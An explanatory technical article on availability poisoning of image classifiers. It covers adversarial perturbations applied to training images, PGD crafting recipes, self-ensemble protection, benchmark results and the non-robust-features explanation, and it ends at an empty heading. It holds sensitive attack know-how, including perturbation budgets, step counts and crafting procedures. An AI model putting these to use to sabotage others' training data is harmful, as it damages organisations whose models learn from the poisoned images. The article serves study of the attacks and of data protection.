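# Adversarial examples as training-data poisons, and what coordination between the poisons adds

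## Attacks on a trained model and attacks on its training data

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. The change is typically too small for a person to notice. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the data a model will learn from, so the model is already damaged when training ends. Researchers long studied these attacks separately. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) connected the two in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They ran an ordinary adversarial-example algorithm over a whole training set, left every label correct, and found that networks trained on the result failed on clean images.

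A training set poisoned in this way contains tens of thousands of small perturbations, sometimes over a million. These perturbations are coordinated if they share patterns or if an optimiser adjusts them all together. Published results are mixed on how much the damage depends on this coordination.

### Classifiers, loss and training

An image classifier is a function $F(x;\theta)$ that takes an image's pixel values $x$ and returns a score for each possible label. Its weights $\theta$ are adjustable numbers, and a modern network has millions of them. A loss function $\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta),y)$ measures how far the scores are from the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It approaches zero as that probability approaches one, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

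Training searches for weights that give a low average loss on a set of labelled images. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of images, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a short distance the opposite way. It repeats this over the whole training set many times, and each full pass is called an epoch. Test accuracy is the share of images held back from training that the finished classifier labels correctly. A network can reach a very low training loss and still have poor test accuracy, which is what the attacks described here aim for.

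Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Some use ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. In experiments by Fowl and colleagues, a ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized network) trained on clean data reached 94.56% on CIFAR-10 and 66.56% on ImageNet. A poisoned network that scores about 10% on CIFAR-10 has therefore learned nothing useful for classifying clean images. A score below 10% is worse than guessing, which means the errors are systematic.

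### Adversarial examples

Training changes the weights and leaves the images alone. An adversarial attack does the reverse. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method:

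$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta),y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value goes up or down by exactly $\epsilon$. In a well-known example, a change of 0.007 per value, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed a network's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon".

The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value. Digital images usually store the red, green and blue values of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which programs divide by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows each value to move by up to 8 steps in either direction, about 3% of the full range. A value of 100 may end up between 92 and 108, and a value of 3 between 0 and 11, because attack programs also clip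 the result to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. The limit applies to each value separately (mathematicians write it as $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation), so the attacker may change every pixel at once. According to Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, researchers commonly consider 8/255 imperceptible. This is more a convention than a finding about human eyesight, as Fowl and colleagues describe even half that budget as "almost imperceptible".

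Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes matter using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 values in total. A budget of 8/255 can therefore shift the score by about 96 times the average size of a weight, even though each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its contributions tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

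A single step relies on the gradient at the starting image, which becomes less accurate as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(F(x^{(t)};\theta),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which clips each value back to within $\epsilon$ of the original image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at different perturbed images but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better.

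Both attacks as written are untargeted, since they push the image away from its correct label without choosing which wrong label the network gives. To aim at a chosen wrong label $t$, the attacker replaces $y$ with $t$ and subtracts the gradient step instead of adding it, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes for the one-step method. This lowers the loss for $t$ and makes the network more likely to give that label.

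Adversarial training is the main defence against such attacks. At every training step, the defender runs an attack such as PGD on the current batch, using the current weights, and trains the network to label the perturbed images correctly. Formally, it minimises over $\theta$ the average of the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on clean test images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network scored 45.8% on test images perturbed by 20 steps of PGD within a budget of 8/255.

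In both adversarial training and training on poisons made with PGD, a network trains on adversarial examples with correct labels. Fowl and colleagues point out that in adversarial training the perturbations keep changing as the network changes, which makes the network insensitive to small changes all around each image. A poisoned dataset contains one fixed perturbation per image, so the network only has to fit that one.

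### Three aims of data poisoning

In a targeted attack, sometimes called an integrity attack, the attacker wants the trained model to misclassify one or a few chosen test inputs and otherwise work normally, so that nobody notices. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to give a chosen label whenever an input contains a hidden trigger, such as a small coloured shape in the corner of an image, and to work normally otherwise. In an availability attack, the attacker wants low accuracy on all clean test inputs. NIST, the US standards institute, lists the three under separate headings in the 2023 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

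The attacker's aim affects how much of the training data they must control. In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Yu and Sakuma (2025) compared published methods and found that backdoor and targeted attacks typically alter less than 10% of the training set, while the earlier availability attacks in their comparison altered all of it. A backdoor can coexist with plenty of clean data because it leaves the rest of the task intact, but an availability attack has to stop the network from learning the task at all.

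Adversarial poisoning is an availability attack, and its literature is hard to search because it goes by many names. Liu and colleagues list "unlearnable examples", "availability attacks", "perturbative availability poisons", "generalization attacks" and "delusive attacks". Papers also disagree on what "indiscriminate" poisoning means. Fowl and colleagues use the word for any objective that concerns overall accuracy rather than one particular test image. Yu and Sakuma reserve it for attacks in which the attacker may insert new samples into the dataset or change existing ones without limit. Such attacks can work by poisoning only a small part of the data, but the poisoned samples look wrong. In what Yu and Sakuma call availability attacks, the number of images stays the same and each image changes only within the budget. Results about inserted samples therefore do not carry over to perturbed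 images, even when papers use the same word for both.

### What the attacker and the victim can do

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes the attack as a game. It starts with a clean training set drawn from the image population of interest. The attacker perturbs the images within the budget and keeps their original labels. The victim then trains a model on the perturbed set, and the score is the model's performance on clean images. Because the labels remain correct, the victim will find no labelling mistakes introduced by the attacker, and an expert relabelling the images by hand will assign the same labels.

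In the usual setting, the attacker can perturb every image in the training set but does not know the victim's network architecture, initial random weights, or training settings, and cannot intervene once the data are released. The attacker can, however, train their own network on the clean data and compute perturbations against it. The attack therefore depends on transfer, meaning that perturbations computed with one network must also work on another. Adversarial examples often transfer between trained networks, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014. Poisoning requires more, because the victim's network does not yet exist when the attacker computes the perturbations, and its weights will depend on them.

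The victim trains a new network from random weights. This assumption matters because many practitioners now start with a network already trained on other data. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strong prior representations in such a network reduce the effect of traditional unlearnable examples.

One motive for an availability attack is sabotage. Tao and colleagues consider companies that scrape training data from public websites and unknown users, and any of those users might want a competitor's product to fail. They cite a survey of 28 organisations in which practitioners feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

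The other motive is protection. Someone who posts photographs or artwork online may want people to be able to look at them without companies being able to train on them. Zhang and colleagues connect this to lawsuits over scraped images, such as *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, and argue that a perturbation takes effect as soon as the data is released, whereas litigation comes after the misuse. This part of the literature reverses the usual terms, so Liu and colleagues call the data owner who adds the perturbations the "defender" and the company that trains on the data the "attacker". The technique is the same for either motive, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, separate unlearnable data from availability poisoning mainly by intent. They also warn that a company could use the technique against competitors. Even protective uses can mix the motives. One of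 the users that Fowl and colleagues propose is a social media company that would protect its members' privacy and also keep the commercial advantage of being the only one able to train on their data. It is uncertain whether the protection would work outside the laboratory, since Zhang and colleagues found little evidence beyond controlled benchmarks.

### The two-level objective

Whatever the motive, the attacker faces the same mathematical problem. In the form that Fowl and colleagues give it, with slightly simplified notation, the attacker wants to solve

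$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y\big)\Big]$$

subject to

$$\theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

The lower line describes the victim, who trains on $n$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, after the attacker has added a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each image. The victim looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the total loss on these perturbed images. The resulting weights are written $\theta(\delta)$ because they depend on the perturbations.

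In the upper line, the attacker maximises the average loss on clean images. Here $\delta$ without an index is the whole collection of perturbations, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of collections that respect the budget, so that $\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon$ for every image. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean images and their labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. In practice nobody has access to all of $\mathcal{D}$, so the attacker uses a sample of clean images instead. The problem is called bilevel because one optimisation contains another.

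For simple models, the attacker can solve the inner problem exactly. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, has a convex training loss, so every minimum training reaches is equally good. Calculus also gives a formula for how the solution changes when a training point moves. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues used this to disrupt a support vector machine with a single optimised poisoning point.

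No such formula exists for deep networks. Their training loss has many minima, and the one the victim reaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the batches, neither of which the attacker knows. Even an attacker who guessed both correctly would need an enormous amount of computation. To improve the perturbations by gradient ascent, the attacker needs to know how the clean loss would change if each pixel of each training image changed slightly. The pixels affect that loss only through the trained weights, so the attacker has to trace their influence through every update of the training run. On CIFAR-10, with 100 epochs and batches of 128 images, there are about 39,000 updates, and the perturbations consist of some 154 million numbers. The resulting gradient is good for only one small step. That step changes the perturbations, which would change the trained weights, so the attacker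 has to train again before taking the next one.

The two-level form also makes the perturbations depend on one another. Each $\delta_i$ affects the clean loss only through weights that come from training on all the images, so the best change to one image depends on the perturbations to the rest. In an attack on a trained model, the weights are fixed, so the attacker can perturb each image independently. Fowl and colleagues avoided the computation required by the two-level problem by attacking a fixed model instead, while other researchers have looked for approximations that need less computation but keep the link through training.

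## Turning an adversarial attack into a poison

Fowl and colleagues avoided the two-level problem by using an already trained network in place of the victim. They trained a classifier, called the crafting model, on the clean images and froze its weights. They then ran an adversarial attack against it on every image in the training set, paired the perturbed images with their original labels, and trained new networks on them.

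### One fixed model for every image

Let $\theta^*$ stand for the weights of the crafting model. In the untargeted version of the attack, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),y_i\big)$$

The inner problem and the average over clean test images are gone. The attacker no longer works out how a network trained on the perturbed images would behave, and only looks for perturbations that maximize the crafting model's loss on the correct labels.

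In the class-targeted version, the attacker chooses a wrong label for each class in advance and minimises the loss on that label:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),g(y_i)\big)$$

The label map $g$ is a permutation with no fixed points, so every class is the target of exactly one other class. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are numbered 0 to 9, Fowl and colleagues sent class $i$ to class $i+3$, wrapping around to 0 after 9. This pushes cats (class 3) towards frogs (class 6), frogs towards trucks (class 9) and trucks towards birds (class 2). A perturbed photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to a person and still has the label "cat", but the crafting model now classifies it as a frog.

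In both versions $\theta^*$ is constant and each term of the sum contains only one perturbation, so optimising each term separately optimises the whole sum. One optimisation over 154 million numbers therefore splits into 50,000 small ones, each over the 3,072 values of a single image. The attacker can solve these in any order and on any number of machines. Fowl and colleagues used this independence when they perturbed ImageNet in batches of 25,000 images, and they note in their appendix that the batching "has no effect on the perturbations since the crafting is independent".

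Each perturbation is therefore computed without using the others. However, they all come from the same crafting model, and in the class-targeted version all images of a class also move towards the same label.

The substitution is not mathematically guaranteed to work, so the case for adversarial poisoning depends on experiments. A high loss on the crafting model does not imply that a network trained on the images will be inaccurate. In adversarial training, for example, networks learn from similar images with correct labels and end up fairly accurate. According to Liu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2021) had found that ordinary adversarial examples, made with 20 steps of PGD, fail as poisons.

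### Computing the perturbations

Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs, then used it as the crafting model for 250 steps of PGD on each image. *Self-Ensemble Protection* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) uses the attack as a baseline and lists a step size of 1/255 for it. At that size, a pixel value can reach the edge of an 8/255 budget in eight steps, so most of the 250 steps refine the pattern within the budget.

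The attack also has to allow for data augmentation. Training programs commonly flip and crop each image at random every time they use it, which makes a small dataset go further. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions could lose its effect after a crop. Fowl and colleagues therefore put augmentation inside the attack. At each step, the program transforms the perturbed image at random, computes the crafting model's loss on the result, and passes the gradient back to the original pixels through the transformation, which must be differentiable. They took the technique from *Witches' Brew* (2020), a paper on targeted poisoning, where it made the poisons about as robust as attacking a large ensemble of networks did.

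The attacker can also use restarts, running PGD several times from different random starting points and keeping the best result. Chen and colleagues describe the original recipe as 250 steps run eight times, or 2,000 gradient computations per image. That is as many passes over the data as 2,000 epochs of training, while the crafting model trains for only 40, so nearly all the computation goes into the perturbations. The two-level problem would still take far more computation, because 250 steps would require 250 complete training runs.

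Fowl and colleagues report that crafting the poisons took about six hours on four GPUs. Their public code, *adversarial poisons*, has an option to run the attack only once per image, which saves time but may weaken the poison, according to the instructions. ImageNet takes much longer. The code divides it into 52 independent subsets that take one to three days each, so a single machine would need 52 to 156 days, while 52 machines could finish in one to three. The finished dataset fills more than 200 gigabytes. The suggested ImageNet command uses a pretrained network and a single run per image.

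### Results on CIFAR-10

Fowl and colleagues trained victims of five architectures from random weights on poisons made with one ResNet-18. An earlier workshop version of the work, *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), already contains these results for the untargeted attack:

| Training images | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
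|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.24% | 94.56% | 94.68% | 94.90% | 92.31% |
| Poisoned, budget 4/255 | 52.97% | 40.14% | 41.06% | 42.91% | 33.99% |
| Poisoned, budget 8/255 | 10.98% | 6.25% | 7.03% | 7.16% | 6.11% |

At 8/255, four of the five victims did worse than random guessing and VGG19 did only slightly better. The attack transferred well to the four architectures that differ from the crafting model's, and it harmed MobileNetV2 slightly more than ResNet-18, the architecture used for crafting. All five victims still labelled at least 99.9% of the poisoned training images correctly, so a company that looked only at training accuracy would see nothing wrong.

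Halving the budget to 4/255 made the poison much less effective, leaving the ResNet-18 with 40.14% accuracy, which is poor but far above chance. The class-targeted attack did better at this budget, reducing the same architecture's accuracy to 23.79%.

In the workshop version, Fowl and colleagues used the class-targeted attack only in the appendix, to test whether a network trained on such images would mislabel clean test images in the same pattern as the attack. They found that it did. In the conference paper, they made the class-targeted attack a method in its own right and added experiments on ImageNet. In the instructions for their code, they call it their "most powerful attack".

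### Untargeted and class-targeted attacks

The difference between untargeted and class-targeted poisons is much larger on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 reached 66.56% accuracy when trained on clean images, 36.63% when trained on untargeted poisons, and 1.45% when trained on class-targeted poisons.

Fowl and colleagues attribute the gap to how concentrated the attack is, meaning how consistently the crafting model assigns the same label to the perturbed images of a class. A successful class-targeted attack makes the model give every image in a class the same label. An untargeted attack only pushes each image away from its true label, so two images of the same class can end up with different labels. These labels can spread out much further on ImageNet, which has 999 wrong labels for each image, than on CIFAR-10, which has nine.

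The spread matters because the victim learns from many images at once. If every image labelled "cat" contains patterns that a network would normally classify as "frog", the victim gets thousands of examples that link frog patterns to the label "cat". It can then misclassify clean frogs as cats. An ImageNet class has roughly 1,300 training images. If an untargeted attack scatters them over dozens of labels, each false association has far fewer examples to support it, and the victim is less likely to learn it.

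This explanation also fits the results at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, where the class-targeted attack was clearly stronger. However, the comparison does not isolate concentration, because the class-targeted attack also uses a different loss. That loss pulls an image towards one label instead of pushing it away from another, which could produce a stronger pattern in each image. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the targeted loss but drawing the target at random for each image.

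Untargeted attacks are also less reliable. In the instructions for their code, Fowl and colleagues call them "more brittle" and say the results depend much more on the random starting perturbations than those of targeted attacks do. They released one of their best untargeted datasets, along with the random seeds that had worked. They note in the paper's appendix that the untargeted results come from one of the better sets of poisons.

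An attacker who runs the untargeted attack once should therefore expect a weaker result than 6.25%. The paper gives a margin of ±0.17 points for that figure, but this seems to come from repeated training on the chosen set of poisons, so it leaves out the variation between sets. Concentration may partly explain the instability. With no target in the objective, the crafting model and the random start determine which wrong labels the images move towards, and some runs may produce a more consistent pattern than others.

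### What makes the attack strong

Fowl and colleagues varied one part of the untargeted attack at a time, always with a budget of 8/255. The second column below gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 victim, and the third gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the five victim architectures. Except where noted, the attacker used PGD with 250 steps against a ResNet-18.

| Attack or crafting model | ResNet-18 victim | All five victims |
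|---|---|---|
| PGD, 250 steps | 6.25% | 6.11–10.98% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 9.87% | 9.87–16.06% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 16.53% | 15.29–25.10% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss | 48.40% | 19.25–59.82% |
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 76.35% | 47.50–76.35% |
| Feature explosion | 83.26% | 78.53–83.26% |
| ResNet-50 as crafting model | 9.71% | 6.82–17.86% |
| Small convolutional network as crafting model | 10.05% | 7.95–15.43% |
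| MobileNetV2 as crafting model | 12.42% | 9.60–21.66% |
| VGG19 as crafting model | 18.53% | 17.59–23.77% |

Poisons improve with more PGD steps, even though PGD usually fools an undefended network long before the fiftieth step. The later steps can keep raising the loss on images that the crafting model already gets wrong, which strengthens the evidence for the wrong class. Liu and colleagues credit the extra steps for the success of 250-step adversarial examples as poisons where 20-step examples had failed. But fifty steps were enough to bring the ResNet-18 down to 16.53%, so the earlier experiment may also have differed in other ways, such as the crafting model or the augmentation.

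The size of a perturbation does not explain the damage. The one-step fast gradient sign method moves nearly every pixel value by the full 8/255, so its perturbations are at least as large as those of PGD, yet the ResNet-18 reached 76.35% accuracy. It reached 90.52% with random noise in place of an attack.

The other two attacks use different objectives. The feature explosion attack maximises the magnitude of the crafting model's feature vector, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final scores. This distorts the network's internal description of the image without steering it towards any particular class, and it made the weakest poison in the comparison. The Carlini–Wagner attack raises the second-highest score so that it overtakes the highest, which steers the image towards a wrong class. It did much more damage than feature explosion, but still far less than PGD.

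An attack can therefore fool a trained network well and still make a mediocre poison. The ranking suggests that the best poisons carry strong evidence for a wrong class. This agrees with another result from the same group, where networks recovered most of their accuracy when trained on the poisons with the labels the crafting model gave them instead of the true ones.

The choice of optimiser and the use of augmentation matter less. Fowl and colleagues replaced PGD with SignAdam, a related optimiser that adapts its steps using earlier gradients, and the ResNet-18 victim scored 6.17%. When they also removed augmentation from the attack, it scored 6.96%. Across the five architectures, augmentation lowered the victim's accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.4 points, although *Witches' Brew* describes it as crucial for its own attack.

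The choice of crafting model has a larger effect, and matching the victim's architecture is not always best. A VGG19 victim reached 20.88% accuracy when trained on poisons made with VGG19, but only 10.98% on poisons made with ResNet-18. ResNet-50, though larger, made weaker poisons than ResNet-18 against every victim. The small convolutional network did about as well as ResNet-50 and clearly better than VGG19. Fowl and colleagues offer no rule for predicting which crafting model will work best, but an attacker who does not know the victim's architecture loses little by using ResNet-18.

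### Attacking several checkpoints at once

Chen and colleagues objected in 2022 that a finished network is a poor stand-in for one that is still learning. They argued that a poison should work against the whole training process, because the victim's weights change throughout it. They refined the attack by looking for perturbed images that a network would misclassify at every stage of ordinary training, on the theory that a network forced to learn from such images would ignore normal ones.

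Their method, self-ensemble protection (SEP), needs only one training run. The attacker trains a ResNet-18 on clean data for 120 epochs and saves copies of its weights, called checkpoints, at equal intervals. Each step of the attack then uses the sum of the gradients from all $K$ checkpoints:

$$G(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x;\theta_k),g(y)\big)$$

Here $\theta_k$ are the weights saved at checkpoint $k$, and $g$ is again a label map. Chen and colleagues mapped CIFAR-10 class $i$ to class $i+5$. The procedure is ordinary class-targeted PGD with $G(x)$ in place of a single model's gradient.

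Combining networks helps only if they differ. Chen and colleagues compared the gradients from different checkpoints for the same 1,000 images and found them nearly orthogonal, meaning that they point in almost unrelated directions. Networks of five different architectures gave similar results. This is limited evidence, because two random vectors with 3,072 entries are also nearly orthogonal. It shows that the gradients differ at individual pixels, but only the poisoning results can show whether these differences are useful.

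The full method has two further parts. The first, feature alignment, replaces the usual loss with a distance between feature vectors. For each checkpoint, the attacker averages the feature vectors of all clean training images in the target class, then perturbs the image being poisoned so that its feature vector moves towards that average. The idea comes from research on neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network to give all images of a class nearly the same feature vector, which makes the average a good representation of a typical image of the class.

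The second part, variance reduction, is meant to find steps that work for all the checkpoints. Before each real step, the program takes 15 trial steps. In each trial, it picks one checkpoint at random, computes its gradient at the trial image, and corrects for how far that checkpoint's gradient differed from the average at the start. The program adds up the corrected gradients over the trials, and the sign of the total gives the direction of the real step.

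Chen and colleagues tested each part while changing pixel values by at most 2/255, less than 1% of their range. For a fair comparison, they reduced Fowl and colleagues' attack from eight runs per image to four. Counting the passes used to train the crafting model, that attack then needed about 1,040 passes over the data, and each version of SEP needed about 1,020. They also tried a conventional ensemble of 30 separately trained networks, which required 30 times as much training as SEP.

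| Attack at 2/255 | ResNet-18 victim | Mean of five victims |
|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues' attack, one crafting model | 41.35% | 45.1% |
| SEP with 30 checkpoints | 19.92% | 21.3% |
| SEP with feature alignment | 16.91% | 19.8% |
| SEP with feature alignment and variance reduction | 14.68% | 17.5% |
| Ensemble of 30 trained networks | 16.32% | 19.9% |

Most of the gain comes from using several checkpoints. This alone lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 21 points, and the two additions lowered it by another five. In a second experiment, which varied the number of checkpoints from 3 to 120, using more than about 30 brought little benefit.

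The conventional ensemble tests the theory behind SEP, because its 30 networks had all finished training and its perturbations did not target the intermediate stages. With the ordinary loss, it still did slightly better on average than the basic version of SEP, so a poison can benefit from an ensemble without fooling networks in the middle of training. The simpler explanation for the ensemble's benefit is that perturbations that work against many different networks are more likely to contain patterns that any new network will learn. SEP's practical advantage is that it gets a varied set of networks from a single training run.

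The usual budget of 8/255 left less room for improvement. The full method reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 4.73%, compared with the 6.25% reported for the earlier attack, and a DenseNet-121's to 3.76%, compared with 6.22%. Chen and colleagues also trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with only ten perturbed, and measured accuracy on clean images from those ten. The ResNet-18 scored 2.30% with the earlier attack and 0.00% with SEP.

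They also held back 2,500 perturbed images and tested the victim models on them. Accuracy stayed close to training accuracy, so someone who tests a model only on data from the same poisoned source would not notice the problem.

SEP changes what the attacker optimises against, but it still computes each image's perturbation separately. It can do this because the checkpoints are fixed before the attack starts and the class averages come from clean images. Chen and colleagues cut the victim's accuracy by more than half at 2/255 without any joint optimisation. So if a jointly optimised attack beats one that uses a single crafting model, the weakness of that single model may explain the difference, rather than any benefit from optimising the perturbations together.

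### How well the 2021 results have held up

Later papers have used adversarial poisoning as a baseline, with mixed results. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) measured 6.94% for the class-targeted attack on CIFAR-10, close to the original figure for the untargeted one. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) found 11.21% with a ResNet-18, and nearly the same with a ResNet-50 and a wider network. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtained a much weaker result of 31.41% (±5.41 points).

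These differences are too large to be noise from training the victims. They may come from how each group made its poisons, for instance with fewer restarts, a different label map or a less suitable crafting model, or from the settings used to train the victims. The 2021 paper showed that separately computed perturbations can push a network's accuracy below chance, but not that every implementation of the attack will do so. A rival method that beats a baseline of 31% has therefore not necessarily beaten the original attack.

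SEP also did less well in the measurements by Wang and colleagues than in its own paper, but it kept its lead, with an accuracy of 9.42% ± 1.72. Their own method takes a similar approach. It uses PGD to move each image towards a shifted label, combining the gradients of several pretrained networks, and then adds a colour shift shared by all images of a class.

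## Why a model trained on these images fails on clean ones

The attacker optimises the perturbations against the crafting model alone, yet they damage a different network, the victim, which is trained later and tested on clean images. According to Fowl and colleagues, this happens because a perturbation adds patterns that networks normally use to recognise another class, and the victim learns to associate those patterns with the wrong label.

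### The argument step by step

The explanation has four steps:

1. Networks trained in the ordinary way rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class in real images but that a tiny perturbation can erase or reverse.
2. An adversarial attack writes non-robust features of another class into the image.
3. The image keeps its original label, so the victim learns to associate those features with that label.
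4. Clean images of the other class contain the same features naturally, so the victim gives them the wrong label.

Fowl and colleagues illustrate this with dogs and cats. Suppose the attacker pushes all 5,000 dog images in CIFAR-10 towards "cat". The victim then finds faint cat patterns together with the label "dog" 5,000 times. When it later receives a clean photograph of a cat, it detects the cat patterns and answers "dog". The attacker made dogs look like cats to the crafting model, and the victim makes the opposite mistake. (The pairing is only an illustration. The label map that Fowl and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 pushes dogs towards ships, and the images it pushes towards "cat" are aeroplanes.)

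The third step is the weakest part of the argument. The visible shape of a dog also predicts the label "dog" in all of these images, and a network that learned only the shapes would do well on clean data. A clean cat has the shape that the victim associates with "cat" but the non-robust features that it associates with "dog", so the argument works only if the victim relies more on the non-robust features than on the shape.

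### Evidence for non-robust features

The definitions and much of the evidence come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a problem with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

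$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero, but fails the second condition even for $\gamma=0$. Ordinary training doesn't avoid such features, since any feature that correlates with the label helps lower the loss.

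To show that networks use them, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that kept, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network. They trained a network on this version in the ordinary way. It labelled 85.4% of clean test images correctly, and 48.2% when an attacker could move each image by a distance of up to 0.25 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). A network trained the same way on the original images scored 95.25% on clean images but only 4.49% under attack. Much of that network's vulnerability therefore came from features in the data.

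A second experiment tested what an attack adds to an image. Ilyas and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD against an ordinary ResNet-50, moving each training image towards a target class. The distance was at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and at most 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes. They then gave the image the target's label, so the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. In one version they drew each target at random, which leaves the visible content with almost no relation to the label. In the other they sent every class to the next one, so that the visible content consistently points to the wrong label. New networks trained on these sets scored as follows on clean, correctly labelled test images:

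| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class, with that class's label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class, with that class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The random version is weaker evidence than the next-class version, even though its scores are higher. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy, because a perturbation can also contain faint traces of them. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replied that the next-class version controls for this. A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, so the robust features in that dataset are still paired with the wrong label, and a network that relied on them would fail on clean images. The 43.7% accuracy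 must therefore come from what the perturbations added.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the next-class images. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that did better on clean test images. This suggests that different networks learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why poisons made with a ResNet-18 work on victims with other architectures.

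### From relabelled images to a poison

The next-class dataset differs from a class-targeted poison only in its labels. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed this out in an addendum two years before Fowl and colleagues published their attack. Write $X^{Y\to Y+1}$ for an image of class $Y$ perturbed towards class $Y+1$. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that

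$$\text{training on }(X^{Y\to Y+1},\,Y+1)\ \text{ leads the network to predict } Y \text{ for a clean } X.$$

The names of the classes make no difference to training. If someone lowers every label by one, the predictions therefore also fall by one:

$$\text{training on }(X^{Y\to Y+1},\,Y)\ \text{ leads the network to predict } Y-1 \text{ for a clean } X.$$

In the second line, the training labels are correct and only the images have changed. Nakkiran concluded that an attacker could make a classifier give the shifted label for 43.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images, labeling cats as birds and dogs as deer.

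The same renaming gives the accuracy of the poisoned network. Ilyas and colleagues found that their network followed the visible content of a clean image, giving it the label of the next class, 16.2% of the time. Lowering the labels by one makes those answers correct. A network trained on these images with their original labels would therefore be right about 16.2% of the time and would give the label of the previous class about 43.7% of the time. This is direct evidence for the third step of the argument, since the network relied on the added features more than twice as often as on the visible content.

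### Tests on the poisons themselves

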